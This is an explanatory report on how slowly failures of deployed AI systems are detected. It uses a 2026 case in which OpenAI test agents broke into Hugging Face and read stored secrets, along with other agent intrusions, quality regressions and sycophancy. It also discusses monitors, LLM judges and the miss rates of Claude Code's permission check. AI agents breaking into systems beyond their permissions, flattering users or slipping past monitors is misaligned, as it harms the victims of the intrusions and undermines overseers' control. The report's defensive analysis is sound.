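Even then, responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping runs. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. If the insurer's operator had taken that long to act after her alert, the claims failure would have produced about 460 extra wrong decisions before she began switching to human adjusters.

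OpenAI learned of its role partly by accident. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the same exchange from an OpenAI conference talk. He dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to July 16, a day earlier than the written report does, but in both accounts OpenAI made the connection on July 20.

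While the facts were still coming out, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that if OpenAI had known nothing about the agents' activities, its ability to monitor them would be in doubt. The August report showed that parts of the company had in fact known about some of the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

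It is harder to say whether an earlier response would have prevented the attack. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from runs launched in July, after the server's rebuild, and they found a new way out. Stopping one run in June would not by itself have stopped the later ones, but it might have led OpenAI to postpone the tests or to find the message board's purpose sooner. Judging the June decision fairly would also require a count of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless, because responders did not know at the time which alert mattered.

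OpenAI now monitors its agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. It says the current system would have alerted its security team to the relevant activity more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents openly discussed their plans, but OpenAI is testing the detector against an incident it already understands. The claim would be more informative if OpenAI also reported how many false alerts the detector raises in ordinary weeks. An alert on July 10 would also have needed a different response from the one on June 27.

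METR's work supports the dates of the agents' actions but not the account of how OpenAI discovered them. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, but their scope excluded the company's investigation process. They also couldn't explain why many runs ended early on July 12. Activity may therefore have declined partly for reasons unrelated to anyone noticing the attack, so the attack's length isn't a reliable measure of how quickly people responded.

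### Other incidents with agents

Three more cases from 2026 have less precise dates. In one, an OpenAI agent was active on the US government's Medicare portal on June 18, and OpenAI learned of it in August, between 44 and 74 days later.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into outside systems during tests dating back to April. Axios reports that Meta made a similar admission about its own models in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's earliest incident went undiscovered for at most about four months, and possibly much less, because a company may discover an incident long before announcing it.

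In March, an internal agent at Meta exposed data for about two hours, including the time it took to notice the exposure and end it. This was much shorter than the other agent incidents, but not necessarily less harmful, because a leak can do most of its damage immediately.

### When answers get worse

In the documented cases, users usually noticed that a model's answers had gotten worse before the company could confirm it. An intrusion eventually leaves something unusual for a security tool to find, such as a new administrator account, but a decline in answer quality may leave no comparable sign.

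Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made its Claude models give worse answers for several weeks. On August 5, 2025, the company's systems began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Users began complaining early in the month, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual mix of feedback and didn't start investigating until late August.

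By then the problem had grown. Updates on August 25 and 26 had introduced two more faults, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, 20 times the original share. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

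Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. Even when complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change.

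Detection was delayed for two reasons. Anthropic's tests gave no usable signal, and user complaints did, but Anthropic had no rule for when they should trigger an alert. Such a rule would have been difficult to write because a service with millions of users always receives complaints, and a fault in 0.8% of requests adds few more.

Finding the cause mattered more than it would at the insurer, whose operator can send every claim to human adjusters without knowing what went wrong. Switching Claude off for everyone would probably have done more harm than the fault, so engineers had to work out which change to undo. They reversed the change behind the character fault on September 2 and corrected the routing on September 4, but the last affected platform did not get the routing fix until September 18. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, lists the matter as resolved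 a day earlier, on September 17.

The same pattern returned the next spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three separate changes, and the delay differed each time:

- On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking that Claude Code did, in order to make it faster. Users soon said it seemed less intelligent. The company first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and it reversed the change on April 7. It had the signal early and took a month to decide that the change was a mistake.
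- On March 26 an update meant to delete old reasoning once, after a long break in a session, began deleting it at every turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments hid the fault from staff who tried to reproduce it, and they needed more than a week to confirm the cause. They fixed it on April 10.
- On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. A broader set of tests, run as part of the investigation into the earlier complaints, then showed a 3% drop on one measure, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

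The April fault was the shortest of the three, and staff were already looking for problems when it appeared. Without the earlier complaints, they might not have run the tests that exposed it.

When a company relies on users to report faults, those who think it is ignoring them may also stop reporting. According to Fortune (2026), several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints.

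OpenAI's best-known quality failure ended sooner. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, staff knew from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

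The more serious delay came before the release. Some expert testers had noticed a real problem, saying that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to good results from its standard tests and a user trial, and released the model. Neither the tests nor the trial measured sycophancy specifically.

If the insurer had a delay like the one in August 2025 and took three weeks to separate real complaints about the faulty update from the normal flow of appeals, its system would make about 42,000 extra wrong decisions before anyone opened an investigation, compared with about 125 in the 90-minute incident.

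### Knight Capital's unread emails

Companies overlooked automated warnings long before they used AI agents. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new software in 2012 but left old code on one of its servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the result in an October 2013 order.

At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, 2012, an internal system at Knight Capital began emailing a group of employees about an error. It sent 97 emails before the stock market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Once trading began, the faulty server sent out millions of unintended orders. In about 45 minutes, the firm made trades that ultimately cost it more than $460 million.

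The warning had arrived 89 minutes before the first bad trade. Knight was not losing money during that time, so staff could have spent an hour investigating and still acted in time. But the emails went to a shared list without naming anyone to act on them, which made them a signal rather than an alert, and sending more of them would not have helped.

### Failures that never become public

These cases can show how delays happen, but not how long the average failure goes unnoticed. A failure that a company catches within minutes usually harms few people and gives outsiders no reason to write about it. During the pandemic, analysts working with systems from FICO, the credit-scoring company, received automatic alerts and prevented mass refusals of card payments. Such successes tend to become known only if someone involved describes them.

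Failures that nobody discovers are also missing from the record. The public cases therefore leave out both the shortest delays and the longest, so readers can't tell from them alone whether the typical delay is longer or shorter than it appears.

If the insurer had 20 failures in a year, it might catch 15 within an hour and correct them quietly. Four might run for three weeks and reach the newspapers, and one might continue without ever being discovered. An outsider would know about only the four reported cases and see an average delay of three weeks, although the insurer had caught most of its failures within an hour.

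The companies also write most of the detailed accounts themselves, and they sometimes revise them. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected the stated length of the attack and its description of the affected datasets after publishing its timeline. Early warnings are also easier to recognise in hindsight. The June 27 alert stands out in a table of events leading to a breach, but the responders who received it did not know what would follow.

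## Why ordinary monitoring misses AI failures

Engineers built most monitoring tools to catch software that has stopped or slowed down. An AI system that makes wrong decisions usually does neither, so these tools miss its failures. Better tools would solve only part of the problem, because the correct answers needed to check decisions often arrive weeks late, several companies may each hold part of the record, and firms have reasons not to look very hard for failures.

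### Success codes don't measure correctness

Operations teams commonly monitor uptime (the share of time a service is available), latency (how long it takes to respond) and the number of error responses. A server can measure all three without evaluating the answer. For example, when a claim reaches an insurer's system, the server passes it to the model, waits for a decision in the expected format and returns a success code. If the model denies a valid claim in that format, the server still returns a success code, the database accepts the entry and the insurer sends the denial letter.

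After the nine o'clock update, the insurer's uptime, latency and error count would therefore stay normal. Latency might even improve. If the update made the model skip the attachments to a claim, it would decide faster, but it would also start denying claims whose evidence was in the attachments.

In Computer Weekly's *Why AI is forcing enterprises to rethink observability*, Jarrod Vawdrey of the software company Domino Data Lab says that "up and running" reveals little about a system that makes decisions. Most people quoted in the article work for vendors, but his point follows from what the tools measure. The article also reports that engineers at the airline Virgin Atlantic assess an AI assistant's replies to customers for accuracy, tone and appropriateness. Uptime checks can't do this because someone or something has to read the replies.

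### Correct answers arrive late

The insurer could measure its error rate directly if it knew the right decision on each claim, but it mostly learns this through appeals. Suppose half of its wrong decisions are denials, one in five customers appeals a wrongful denial, and an appeal takes three weeks to arrive. Before the update, the system wrongly denies 1,000 claims a day, which leads to 200 justified appeals three weeks later. The update doubles both the wrongful denials and the appeals that result from them, but for the first three weeks the appeals desk still receives about 200 a day, because those customers are contesting decisions made before the update. A manager who checked the appeal figures after a week would find them normal and might conclude that the update had gone well.

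Appeals also reveal only errors that hurt the customer. A customer who receives money she wasn't owed has no reason to complain, so an update that made the system overpay might never show up in appeals. A participant in the NIST workshops said people tend to ignore automated requests for feedback, such as pop-up surveys, or answer only when they are unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can.

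The insurer can shorten the delay by paying adjusters to decide some claims again on the same day, using the whole file. Some organisations can't shorten the delay, however much they spend. For example, a bank whose model predicts whether borrowers will default within five years has to wait for some of them to default.

### One bad output proves little

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random from the most likely candidates, so it can decide the same insurance claim differently on different runs. Suppose an adjuster reports that the system denied a valid claim, and an engineer runs the claim again. If the model denies this claim one time in ten, the rerun will probably end in approval, and she may close the report. She would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

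Seeing it still wouldn't prove that the update was to blame. If the old version denied the same claim one time in twenty, she would need roughly 430 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

Other claims present the same difficulty. The system made 2,000 wrong decisions a day before the update, so after the error rate doubles, about half of the wrong decisions would have happened anyway. An engineer can often prove a bug in conventional software by reproducing one crash, but here the evidence is a change in the error rate, which takes many checked decisions to estimate. One workshop participant called recording uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated".

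There are exceptions. If the system issues a $12,000 payment when it may only recommend one, that single action proves a failure.

### Each company holds part of the record

The insurer probably relies on other companies for parts of its claims system. One may run the language model, and another may sell the claims application that the insurer deploys. The model provider knows which version of the model answered. The application vendor knows what instructions and documents the model received. The insurer has the claim file, the payment and any appeal. If the model denied a claim because the application had dropped page four of a repair bill, someone would have to compare all three companies' records to find the cause.

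Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same difficulty at a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. The bank may be willing to pay for complete logs, but the data is spread across companies that don't share it. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers don't know how people use their models unless the deployers monitor that use and tell them. Deployers, in turn, don't see how developers run the models. When Anthropic's servers misrouted some Claude requests in August 2025, a business customer could have noticed worse answers but would have had no record of the routing.

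Companies may also be unable to share their activity logs, which can contain personal data that a firm may not legally pass on without consent. Vendors also often promise business customers privacy. When many agents work together, messages take time to travel between them, so no monitor can capture what every agent is doing at the same instant. Some activity never reaches the firm's logs because employees use AI services through personal accounts.

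Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. The format would make logs easier to combine, but the companies would still have to agree to combine them.

### Nobody owns the problem

Responsibility is often just as divided inside a firm, and 38% of Cisco's respondents reported no clear owner for monitoring AI. A failure can go unnoticed in such a firm even if every team does its job, because each team watches only the numbers it is responsible for.

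At the insurer, engineers are responsible for uptime, data scientists for accuracy in tests before release, claims managers for the backlog and the finance department for payouts. After the faulty update, none of these measures looks bad. Uptime is normal, the tests are over and the backlog hasn't grown. If most of the new errors are denials, payouts fall, which the finance department may welcome.

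Participants in the NIST workshops asked who is responsible for fixing incidents and, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" To answer both questions, the insurer would need to give one person responsibility for the error rate and the authority to act when it rises.

### Checking everything costs money and exposes personal data

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool use becomes impractical because of the cost of storing and processing the logs. That is more plausible for agents that take hundreds of steps than for the claims system. If each claim's record took up a megabyte, the insurer would store 100 gigabytes a day. A large company can afford that much storage, though checking the decisions costs more.

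A second AI model could do the checking. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, programs that scan a model's outputs for policy violations, once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on the small share that looked risky. The insurer may not save as much, because a light check has less to find. A dangerous request often contains something suspicious, but a wrongly denied claim may look just like a correctly denied one until someone reads the file.

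Human reviewers could check a sample instead. Srikumar and Nguyen mention that network security teams log as little as one packet of data in a thousand. At that rate, the insurer would review 100 claims a day, which would take a little over three hours at two minutes each. The reviewers would find two errors on an average day before the update and four after it. But even before the update, they would find four or more on about one day in seven by chance, so a single day with four errors wouldn't show that the error rate had risen.

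If the insurer reviewed one claim in a hundred, four adjusters could do the work, and the expected count would rise from 20 to 40. Chance almost never produces a jump of that size, so the insurer could confirm the failure within a day. Reviewing the same 1,000 claims within an hour would take about 33 adjusters working at once, at every hour of the day.

Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. Claims contain medical reports and bank details, and copying them into a monitoring system lets more people see them and gives attackers another place to steal them from. The insurer could remove the sensitive parts, but a reviewer who can't see the medical report may be unable to tell whether the denial was wrong. Rao and colleagues quote research that calls this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". Even logs without names can identify people, since the times and details of an agent's actions may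 reveal whom it was acting for.

Srikumar and Nguyen want firms to decide, before they start logging, what to record, who may read it and how long to keep it. A sensible compromise for the insurer might be to keep basic facts about every decision and full files only for the reviewed sample, though the insurer would then have less material for reconstructing a failure outside that sample.

### What practitioners told NIST

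The NIST report is the broadest account of these difficulties. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal participants, another 26 outside specialists, and the third 157 people from the NIST AI Consortium. The report thanks about 200 outside experts and gives a total of more than 250 participants, but the workshop figures add up to 216.

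The centre's staff also collected papers that described real monitoring or proposed ways to measure AI systems in use. They began with 23 and followed citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87. Two reviewers then sorted statements from the papers and workshops by theme. The report divides the difficulties that applied to every type of monitoring into five groups.

| Group | What participants and papers described | How it might affect the insurer |
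|---|---|---|
| Trusted methods and tools | No agreed standards; useful measures differ from one use to another; results vary | It has no industry norm for an acceptable error rate |
| Visibility and transparency | Little access to a model's components and data; weak channels for sharing incidents | It doesn't hear that another insurer had trouble with the same model |
| Pace of change | Vendors add features quickly; human review can't keep up as use grows | A new update arrives before staff have assessed the last one |
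| Incentives and culture | Competition rewards speed; internal approvals slow studies down; disclosure brings little benefit | A vendor omits monitoring that customers won't pay for |
| Resources | Computing and reviewers are expensive; qualified staff are scarce | It can't spare adjusters to check a sample |

Other difficulties belong to one of the report's six categories of monitoring:

- For functionality, participants lacked baselines, ground truth and good ways to detect drift.
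- For operations, they had trouble collecting logs from equipment in many places.
- For human factors, they knew too little about who was using a system, what those people wanted and how their behaviour changed.
- For security, the specific difficulty was deception, since a model that recognises monitoring might behave well only while someone is watching.
- For compliance, firms struggled to follow changing rules and rarely tracked violations of their own terms of service.
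- For large-scale impacts, the field lacked measures of benefit to people and ways to record harm spread thinly across thousands of them.

An insurer that never measured its usual 2% error rate has no baseline, so it can't recognise 4% as unusual, however much data it collects.

One participant also said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another found it unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. OpenAI's responders had the same problem of an unclear plan after their June 2026 alert, and a firm that buys a detector without deciding what would justify a halt may have it too.

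The report collects views and doesn't measure how common any problem is. Its charts count statements and papers by category, so they show what participants and researchers chose to discuss. For example, workshop participants spoke relatively more about human factors, while the papers dealt relatively more with security. NIST staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the quotations are near-verbatim. Invitations to the smaller workshops went to people who already knew about monitoring, so firms that do no monitoring probably contributed little. In *New Report*, NIST describes the report's main contribution as identifying and documenting challenges.

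The report also predates the large agent incidents of 2026, since both the workshops and the search for papers ended by June 2025.

### Who gains from looking

A firm pays for monitoring up front, while its customers bear much of the harm from a failure it misses. For example, an insurer saves money on each wrongly denied claim unless the customer appeals. Some workshop participants said that AI makers and deployers across the industry had too little reason to worry about harm to other people, and that vendors had no incentive to build monitoring unless customers would pay for it.

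Finding a failure can also hurt the insurer, which may have to reopen old claims, tell its regulator and hand over its logs in a lawsuit. One participant observed that some firms have an incentive to withhold information that would help society but make them look bad. Other pressures, such as the cost of handling appeals and the risk of a scandal, encourage firms to look for failures, but they are weakest for small errors spread over many customers. Laws can change these incentives by requiring firms to monitor.

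### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets monitoring duties for "high-risk" systems. These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed many of them. The later dates depend on whether the system falls under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring, or Annex I, which lists product laws, including those for medical devices.

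| Duty | What the Act requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Providers build in automatic recording of events; providers and deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | December 2, 2027 (Annex III) or August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
| Human oversight | Providers design the system so that people can notice anomalies and stop it; deployers assign competent people with the authority to do so | Same |
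| Monitoring by deployers | Deployers follow the provider's instructions for monitoring; if they see a serious risk, they suspend use and inform the provider and authorities | Same |
| Monitoring by providers | Providers collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan | August 2, 2026 |
| Incident reporting | Providers report serious incidents to national authorities | August 2, 2026 |

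The last two duties kept their original date, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists them as in force. But their immediate effect is doubtful because they apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't take effect until December 2027 at the earliest. The amended Act also exempts most systems already in service by the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030.

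It isn't clear that the insurer's system would count as high-risk. Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't mention claims. The European Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Even if the system did count, an insurer that had it in service before December 2027 could run it without these duties until it significantly redesigned the system. This might give the insurer a reason to delay a redesign that would make the system safer.

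The Act doesn't explicitly require live detection. It sets no maximum detection delay and doesn't say that a monitor must send alerts. Its human oversight provision comes closest, because people can't stop a system in time if they don't know it is failing. An authority could reasonably conclude that oversight without alerts isn't effective for a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day, though a person reading each decision might be enough for a system that makes ten a week.

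The Commission must publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans, including a template, by September 2, 2027. The amending regulation makes the template voluntary, whereas the original Act called for a binding one. This lets firms fit their plans to their systems, but it also makes it easier for them to write little about speed.

### Deadlines that start with awareness

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing that its AI system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider has at most 15 days to report, counted from the day when it, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The developer guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting* lists shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for the most severe or widespread cases.

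Suppose two providers' systems each injure a patient on March 1. The first provider detects the incident that day and must report it by March 16. The second has no detector, learns of the injury from a lawsuit on September 1 and has until September 16. Both can report on time, but the second avoids questions from the authorities for six more months. Because the deadline depends on when a provider learns of an injury, it gives neither provider a reason to look sooner.

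A deadline that started with the incident itself would also have a drawback, because a provider that discovered an old failure would already be late and might be tempted to keep quiet. The Act relies on a separate monitoring duty to make providers look for failures. A provider that deliberately avoided collecting data would breach that duty even if it met every reporting deadline. According to the developer guide, a first report may be incomplete, so a firm can report before it understands the cause.

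The awareness rule therefore probably weakens firms' motive to look for incidents, but only where authorities don't enforce the monitoring duty. No study seems to have examined whether firms look less because of the rule. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one aim of incident reporting. Reports can only serve that aim if someone has noticed the incident.

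Many wrong decisions wouldn't trigger a report in any case. The Act reserves "serious incident" for outcomes such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The insurer's 125 extra errors might involve none of these.

### When testing and audits are a better use of money

Live detection may not even be the faster option for slow, reversible decisions. Suppose the insurer has a second model that proposes terms for 200 business policies a month, and no offer goes out for 60 days. With an error rate of 2%, the model makes four mistakes a month, and if the rate suddenly doubled, it would make eight. The model makes only about seven decisions a day, so a live monitoring system would have too little data to detect the change quickly. One employee could check all 200 proposals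 in a day and correct every mistake before a customer saw it.

Testing before release can also do more than live detection for some sudden failures. Before installing the nine o'clock update, the insurer could have run it on 5,000 old claims without waiting for ground truth, because adjusters had already determined the right answers. The old version would have got about 100 wrong and the new one about 200, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The test would have used a twentieth of a day's computing and harmed no customers. Preparing the answers would take about 167 hours at two minutes a claim, but the insurer could reuse them for later updates.

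Testing has limits that monitoring doesn't. An insurer that tests a model on old claims can't test it on next year's repair prices or a new kind of fraud, and it can't test its model provider's unannounced changes. Anthropic's tests missed the decline in Claude's answers, and OpenAI's missed ChatGPT's flattery. An audit catches some of what tests miss, but only after the failure has run for weeks or months.

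The insurer would benefit more from hiring another adjuster for the claims sample than from spending the same money on live checks of the policy model. It should test each update to the claims system before deploying it, since that is the cheapest way to stop a bad one. It would still need live detection for failures that begin between updates or that its test claims don't cover.

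## What can be watched while the system runs

Signals that arrive within seconds of a failure mostly show whether the software is working. Signals that show whether a decision was right usually take longer, cost more or depend on a second model that makes its own mistakes. The table lists signals roughly from quickest to slowest, with the lags the insurer might expect.

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | Lag | Cost | Failures it misses |
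|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure metrics | Response times, error codes, queue lengths | Readings of the software's health | Seconds | Very low | Wrong decisions in the right format |
| Fixed rules | A decision and the limits on it | Pass or fail | Milliseconds | Low to run, but staff must write and update the rules | Anything no rule covers |
| Classifier or judge scores | A decision with some or all of the file | A score or verdict, sometimes with reasons | Under a second to a minute | From about 1% of the system's computing to as much again | Errors outside the material it reads, and errors it shares with the model |
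| Tool-call sequence | The log of an agent's steps | Missing, repeated or forbidden steps | Seconds, often before the last step | Low with rules, higher with a judge | Bad judgement after correct steps |
| Known-answer cases | Old claims with settled answers | The error rate on those claims | About an hour | Extra model runs and adjusters' time | Trouble with new kinds of claim |
| Distribution shifts | Counts of claims and decisions | Distance from a normal period | An hour to a day | Low | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
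| Overrides, complaints and appeals | People's objections | Counts and reasons | Minutes for an override, weeks for an appeal | Staff time | Errors that nobody notices or contests |

### Metrics and fixed rules

Response times and error codes are easy to collect and reveal an outage quickly. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) shows that a check that looks for little beyond outages can miss problems with an agent's work. The study used simulated conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a hard-coded requirement. In one set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent gave no answer. It passed another 144 in which the agent answered but a language model noted a problem with its work.

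A fixed rule compares a decision with a written limit. For example, a rule can block any payment above the insurer's $10,000 limit. It runs in milliseconds, gives the same result every time and is easy to explain to a regulator. But it would not catch the system denying a customer's valid $900 claim, because no payment exceeds the limit.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how well eight rules could catch an agent's faults at a simulated refund desk. The agent had to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, pay or escalate, and reply. Mohammadi planted single faults in correct runs to make 300 faulty runs, and compared these with 100 correct ones. The rules caught every fault of four types, such as a refund without an eligibility check, and raised no false alarms. They caught none of the other two types, in which the agent looked up the order again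 instead of reading the policy, or added an invented promise to its reply.

A further rule that required the steps in a set order caught all 50 runs with the unread policy, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that had passed the original eight rules. An agent can often do a job properly in more than one order, so strict ordering rules may flag a lot of harmless variation.

Rules also allow a quick response to a new attack. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Cisco's analysts can write a text-matching rule for an attack without retraining a model. The analysts then generate more examples to train a detector to recognise reworded versions. These detectors often miss attacks unlike their training data. They must also flag very little legitimate traffic, because real attacks are rare.

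### A second model as judge

A classifier sorts outputs into categories, such as permitted and forbidden, and usually returns a score. A language model acting as a judge receives an output with written instructions and returns a verdict. Either can assess decisions that no fixed rule covers. A rise in the share of outputs marked as bad could reveal the insurer's nine o'clock failure.

The judge's usefulness depends heavily on what it reads. Mohammadi gave one judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the correct ones. Four of the six fault types left the reply unchanged, so the judge read the same text as in the correct run and flagged both equally often. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, but none of those flags came from detecting the fault.

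If 5% of runs were faulty, only 9% of that judge's flags would point to a real fault. At the insurer, a judge that flagged a third of correct decisions would produce about 32,000 false flags a day.

The same model did much better when it received every step and instructions to check each one. It flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. With so few correct runs, the true rate of false flags could be as high as 3.6%, or about 3,500 a day at the insurer. The model also rarely checked the reply itself. Of four invented promises, it caught one every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged every correct run.

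Both were small models that Mohammadi ran on a single workstation, so stronger judges may do better. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge of phone-operating agents reached 90.9% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successful runs and its accuracy on failed runs. On some runs, at least four of the five judging methods in the analysis were still wrong. *OmniStepBench* (2026) documents 143 cases in which a judge gave credit that the record of the run didn't support, often because it took plausible text as proof that the agent had finished the work.

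*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's mistakes depend on the runs it reads, so a firm generally can't assume that an error rate measured on one agent applies to another. The insurer would need to compare its judge's verdicts with those of adjusters on its own claims, and repeat the comparison after a major update.

A judge that flags a problem is no help if nothing acts on its verdict. Reviewers of the coffee-ordering agent found nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, of which the automated gate caught two. In a larger batch they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate caught none. The judge had often flagged problems, but nobody had connected its scores to the gate. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about shopping carts or order confirmations going wrong. It filed 113 of them under brand voice because its scoring form had only three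 headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation).

### Shared blind spots

A judge may approve a wrong decision because it would have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models in this way, especially models from the same provider. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes the same risk when a GPT-based judge grades clinical text written by a GPT model, since both may lack the same medical knowledge. The insurer would face this risk if one model both read medical reports and checked the resulting decisions.

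Buying the judge from another company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs with trusted labels. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that they always erred together. The paper converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

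effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

n is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. For these three judges, the result is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than the average single judge at 92%.

Larger panels have the same problem. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two models built for making decisions and found that their errors also overlapped with those of general language models. These benchmark results don't give a correlation for insurance claims, but they are a reason not to treat a unanimous verdict as proof that the judges are right.

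Giving the judge different information may help more than choosing a different brand of judge. If the faulty update drops attachments from claims, a judge that receives its copy of each claim from the same software will agree with the wrong denials. The insurer could send it the original file instead. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this approach. It compared separate classifiers with a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal calculations. Errors overlapped less between the probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone.

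### Following an agent's steps

If the claims system works as an agent, its log shows whether it opened the policy and checked coverage before it issued a payment. A detector can spot a skipped step before the customer receives anything, but the sequence of steps alone doesn't show whether the agent misread a policy it opened.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a live check of this kind for its programming agent. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without the check. For riskier actions, a separate Claude model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could sway the checking model's decision. The checking model first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged.

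The quick stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees. Adding the slower stage cut this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of missed violations from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user.

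*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test, found a much higher miss rate on tasks where the user left the limits of the job unclear. According to besthub.dev's summary of the test, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system let through 81% of the dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Some of the misses were file edits that never reached the checking model, but the model still missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach it. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so 81% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human verification, so the labels may contain errors common to both models.

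### Known answers in live work

The insurer can add old claims whose correct answers are already settled to the live stream and count how many the system gets wrong. If it added 1,000 an hour to the usual 4,167, the expected number of errors among the old claims would rise from 20 to 40 in the first hour after the bad update. The model would have to process 24% more claims, but the insurer wouldn't need 33 adjusters working at once to get a result that quickly.

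Staff would have to stop the test claims before they led to real payments or letters. The claims would also need believable dates, since the system might process an old claim differently. Unlike a test before release, this method can catch a model change that a supplier hasn't announced, but it is no better than such a test at revealing drift.

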